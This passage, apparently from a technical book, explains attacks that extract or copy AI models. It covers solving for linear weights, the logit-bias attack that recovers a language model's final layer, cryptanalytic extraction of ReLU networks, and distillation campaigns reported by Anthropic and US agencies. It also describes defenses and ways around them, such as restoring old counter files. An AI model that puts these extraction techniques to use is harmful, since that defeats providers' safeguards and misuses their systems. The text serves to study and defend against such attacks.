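Credentials are the easiest part of an agent to protect, because the machine running the agent usually needs only what a key gives access to, not the key itself. Suppose an agent looks up company records in a database that charges the agent's owner for each search. If the client on a user's machine holds the database key, the user can copy it and run searches at the owner's expense. To keep the key off that machine, the client can instead send each search to the owner's server, which checks the user's account, queries the database with the key, and returns only the records.

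This arrangement delays every search and lets the owner's server see what the user is looking for. If either is unacceptable, the server can give the client a temporary credential that allows, for example, 20 searches within the next 15 minutes. The user can still copy the credential, but can steal at most 20 searches with it. This approach uses Hohl's time limit without the scrambling, so it avoids the questions he left open about scrambling. The database runs on a machine that the user does not control, and it enforces whatever expiry time the owner chooses.

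An agent that works without a connection has neither option. If a phone app contains the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it must also contain the system prompt and every skill file the model may need. The owner can run everything in a TEE where one is available and large enough. Otherwise, the owner should leave its own credentials out of the app and assume users can read the prompt.

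## What a model gives away through its answers

A customer can build a copy of a model without seeing its weights, by asking it questions and using each question and its answer as a training example. Hiding the weights better doesn't prevent this, because the customer needs only the answers, which are what customers pay for.

### Solving for the weights

The simplest models need only a few answers. Take a bank that scores loan applications with a linear model of two inputs, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, where $b$ is a fixed offset. An outsider who knows the form of the model but none of its numbers asks for three scores:

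| Input | Score | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | $b = 1$ |
| (1, 0) | 4 | $w_1 = 4 - 1 = 3$ |
| (0, 1) | −1 | $w_2 = -1 - 1 = -2$ |

He now has an exact copy of the model. For the input (5, 2), he can calculate 15 − 4 + 1 = 12 without asking the bank. A model with $d$ inputs has $d$ weights and one offset, so $d + 1$ queries are enough if no answer can be worked out from the others. Asking about (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would have revealed only the offset and the sum of the two weights.

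Many models turn the score $z$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. This is called logistic regression, and it is no harder to copy, because anyone who sees the probability can recover the score with $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A reported probability of 0.982 means a score of 4.0.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) were the first to demonstrate model copying against commercial services, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them through the interface that any customer would use. A logistic model on Amazon that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy. On BigML, they copied two decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All these copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries needed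 to copy a logistic model did not depend on how much data the owner had used to train it, and at Google's prices a typical one would have cost less than ten cents to copy.

Decision trees have no equation to solve, but the services also returned a confidence value, which usually differed from one end point of the tree to another. Tramèr and colleagues changed one input at a time, and a new confidence value showed where the tree had taken a different branch.

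Services could return only the label, such as "approve" or "reject", without confidence values. An attacker then learns only which side of a boundary each input falls on and has to search for the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that matched the original more than 99 per cent of the time, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with confidence values.

### The last layer of a language model

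In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered weights from commercial language models. They attacked the final matrix $W$, which turns $h$ internal numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The number $h$ is the model's hidden width, and it is much smaller than the vocabulary. For example, a model might produce 100,000 scores from only 2,048 internal numbers.

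The model's width, $h$, therefore limits how the scores can vary. If a model had three tokens and a width of two, every list of scores would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker can collect score lists for many random prompts and count the independent directions they span. The count stops growing when it reaches $h$. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, it stopped at 2,048, the true width.

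The same lists also reveal the matrix, but only up to a symmetry. If $g$ is the list of internal numbers and $G$ is any invertible $h \times h$ matrix, then

$$(WG)(G^{-1}g) = Wg$$

For example, doubling every weight in $W$ and halving every internal number leaves the scores unchanged. The attacker gets $WG$ and cannot tell from the answers what $G$ is.

No commercial service showed complete score lists. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token $R$ that would otherwise have come first. If $y$ is a returned log-probability and $z$ the original score, then

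$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query gave four scores relative to $R$, so the attacker could work through the vocabulary four tokens at a time. OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
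| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The final matrix is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to continue to the next layer, and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. But the width gives a competitor a hint of the model's overall size.

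OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense is to refuse requests that both set a token's bias and ask for log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities altogether does not stop the attack, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals the token's score. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score. Replacing the bias with a list of forbidden words would stop the attack, but some customers use the bias for legitimate work.

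### Exact copies of small networks

Cryptographers have gone further with small networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$. The output of such a network is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks, where a neuron switches on or off. In the one-neuron network

$$y = 2\max(0,\; x_1 + 3x_2 - 6)$$

the output stays at zero until the sum in brackets becomes positive. Beyond that point, raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 2 to the output and raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 6, so the attacker learns that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. The position of the kink gives the offset.

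With many neurons, the attacker also has to find out which side of its kink each neuron is active on. The functions $\max(0, z)$ and $\max(0, -z)$ have the same kink and differ only by the linear function $z$, which other neurons can hide. Trying every combination for a layer of 100 neurons would take $2^{100}$ attempts.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers overcame these obstacles. The first attack of this kind on fully connected networks dates from 2020, and a 2024 method found the neurons' signs in polynomial time. Other researchers then extended the attacks to services that return only a label and, in 2026, to convolutional networks. Label-only attacks on convolutional networks with max pooling, a common step that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, remain an open problem.

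Researchers disagree about how well the label-only attacks scale. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that a neuron that is almost always active can stop an attack, since the attacker has to see it switch off to learn its weights, and this becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. It proposes recovering such weights indirectly, from later layers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) claims to recover all the signs exactly in polynomial time, but that is a separate step from observing a neuron that hardly ever switches. Other work from autumn 2026 tries to relax the attacks' conditions, including *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), which deals with attackers who do not know the network's structure.

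None of this yet threatens a 70-billion-parameter language model. Carlini and colleagues give a three-layer network of 100 neurons as an example of what earlier research studied, and list several reasons why those methods do not carry over to language models. The methods look for kinks by changing an input number slightly, but an attacker can only change a language model's input by replacing one token with another. Language models also contain attention and normalisation steps that the methods cannot handle, and services round their outputs. A small image classifier in a phone app is a more realistic target, because its user may be able to feed it any numbers.

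### Training on the answers

A competitor who wants a useful model does not have to recover any weights. In distillation, he trains a student model on a teacher's answers. For questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the teacher's answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, he adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which makes the teacher's answers as likely as possible under the student. The student can have a different size and architecture, and ordinary text is enough to train it. If it starts from a public checkpoint, it already knows the language and only has to learn what the teacher does better. The black-box baseline used to judge disguised weights is a small-scale version of the same thing.

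Distillation produces a student model that approximates the original, with no guarantee that the two will match on questions unlike those in the training set. The student learns more from detailed answers. A classifier output of "cat 70 per cent, fox 25 per cent" contains more information than "cat" alone, and a language model's written reasoning includes the steps to an answer as well as the answer itself.

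### What developers have reported

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over using it on a rival's model without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have trained on its data. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that American companies such as OpenAI had not explained their accusations in detail. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies of coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

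Anthropic published the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based the accusation on internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said other companies had seen the same actors on their services. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

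A letter to two US senators followed in June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that it attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, covers seven companies and gives these counts for five of them:

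| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two cannot be added together. Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers its answers, and kept exchanges for training. It also says Alibaba used Claude for general AI research.

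These figures come from a company accusing its competitors, and they are drawn mostly from records that outsiders cannot check. Account data can be good evidence of who sent the requests, but it is weaker evidence of what happened to the answers. The counts also do not show how much any rival model improved, though Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

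The US government has taken the same side. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

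Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered the June letter. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation and described the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's progress. He was speaking as an outside expert, though Anthropic's September report later named SenseTime too. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself, but objects to the lack of permission and the use of fake accounts.

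### Making copying slower and easier to notice

A provider can make each answer less useful for training other models. Claude, for example, now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic reports that several of the accused companies found ways to make the model restate the hidden reasoning, and it has since restricted how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. Summaries also prevent honest customers from checking the model's reasoning step by step.

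Limits on the number of queries work better against exact extraction than against distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A daily limit of 150 exchanges per account would interfere with many programmers' work, but 20,000 accounts could still send 3 million a day, and Anthropic says a single reseller network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once.

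The provider therefore has to find out who is behind the accounts. Anthropic asks suspicious users to prove their identity and bans those who don't. Resellers get around such checks with false identities and stolen payment cards. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors, so it didn't need an account to get them.

Providers detect extraction by looking for patterns across accounts. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for expert data analysis, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, are suspicious even if each request looks ordinary. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the agencies' advisory, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. To hide this traffic, resellers mix it with ordinary customers'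 requests. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often defeated the detection methods proposed in research.

The agencies suggest that providers respond to a user they suspect by varying the style of the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning or switching the account to a weaker model without notice. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then pay for worse answers and not know why. The advisory also says that the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers to detect such measures. Safeguards can still divert an attacker. Anthropic says the cybersecurity safeguards on its Fable model spoiled Zhipu's results, so Zhipu gave up on the model and turned to others it considered less well protected.

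### Marks that help prove copying

An owner can also prepare evidence for a later dispute. A fingerprint is a set of secret questions to which the owner has trained the model to give odd answers. Suppose there are 20 nonsense questions, each with one assigned answer out of 1,000 equally likely words. The chance that an unrelated model would give at least five of the assigned answers is about

$$\binom{20}{5}\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^5 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-11}$$

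or one in 60 billion. The owner should deposit the questions and answers with a third party beforehand. Otherwise, the suspect can claim that the owner searched for suitable questions after seeing the other model.

This kind of fingerprint is most useful against someone who has copied the weights, because the copy gives the same odd answers to the secret questions. Further training may remove those answers, however. The fingerprint is much less useful against distillation, because the student model is never trained on the secret questions.

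A watermark in the answers themselves suits that case better. Before the model picks each token, the owner's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves and slightly favours one of them. Ordinary text should contain tokens from the favoured half about 50 per cent of the time. If a text of $n$ tokens contains $G$ of them, the owner calculates

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

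If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, $z$ is 4.2, a score that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. A student model trained on many such answers may learn a weaker form of the same preference. If only 51 per cent of the student's tokens were favoured, the owner would need about 40,000 tokens to reach a $z$ of 4. Rewording the answers before training would weaken the signal further, and a student trained on several teachers' answers would show less of each teacher's preference.

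To check for either kind of mark, the owner must find the copy and get answers from it. The owner cannot do this if a competitor uses the copy only inside his own company. When the owner can test the copy, the result could link a particular defendant to the copied model, a link that courts have asked for in trade-secret cases.

### When the customer owns the machine

Nearly all these controls depend on a server that the model's owner runs. If the 70-billion-parameter model runs on a customer's own server, the model's owner cannot see the queries or limit their rate. An H100 running the four-bit version generates at most 96 tokens per second when it handles one request at a time, so the customer could collect 150,000 answers of 200 tokens each in less than four days. Handling several requests at once would shorten that time. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February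 2026.

If the software that picks the tokens runs outside the protected area, the customer can also read the complete list of scores for every token. He could then find the last layer without the bias trick, and slightly more than 8,192 prompts would be enough for a model as wide as LLaMA 65B. He could also switch off the watermark by choosing the tokens himself.

A TEE can restore some of the controls if the approved program enforces them. The program can pick the tokens inside the protected area, add the watermark, return only text and count the answers. But if it saves the count on the customer's disk, the customer can put back yesterday's file and start again from a lower number. The owner's key service can prevent this by keeping the count itself and authorising, say, 50,000 answers at a time. The program has to request more when these run out, so the server needs a regular connection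 to the owner, which some customers chose local installation to avoid.

Detection conflicts with privacy, because a hospital that keeps its records on the premises will not send its questions to the model's owner for inspection. The detector could run inside the TEE and report only a warning or a daily total, which the hospital could verify by inspecting the detector's source code. But the owner could no longer compare accounts, which exposes most large campaigns, and a customer with a legitimate need for a million answers a month could also use them to train a student model.

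The 1.5-billion-parameter model on the phone may have to work offline. If the app keeps a count of answers, the user can defeat it by altering the app or restoring an old copy of its data. Even a count kept in tamper-resistant hardware limits only one phone, and someone who wants more answers can buy another phone.
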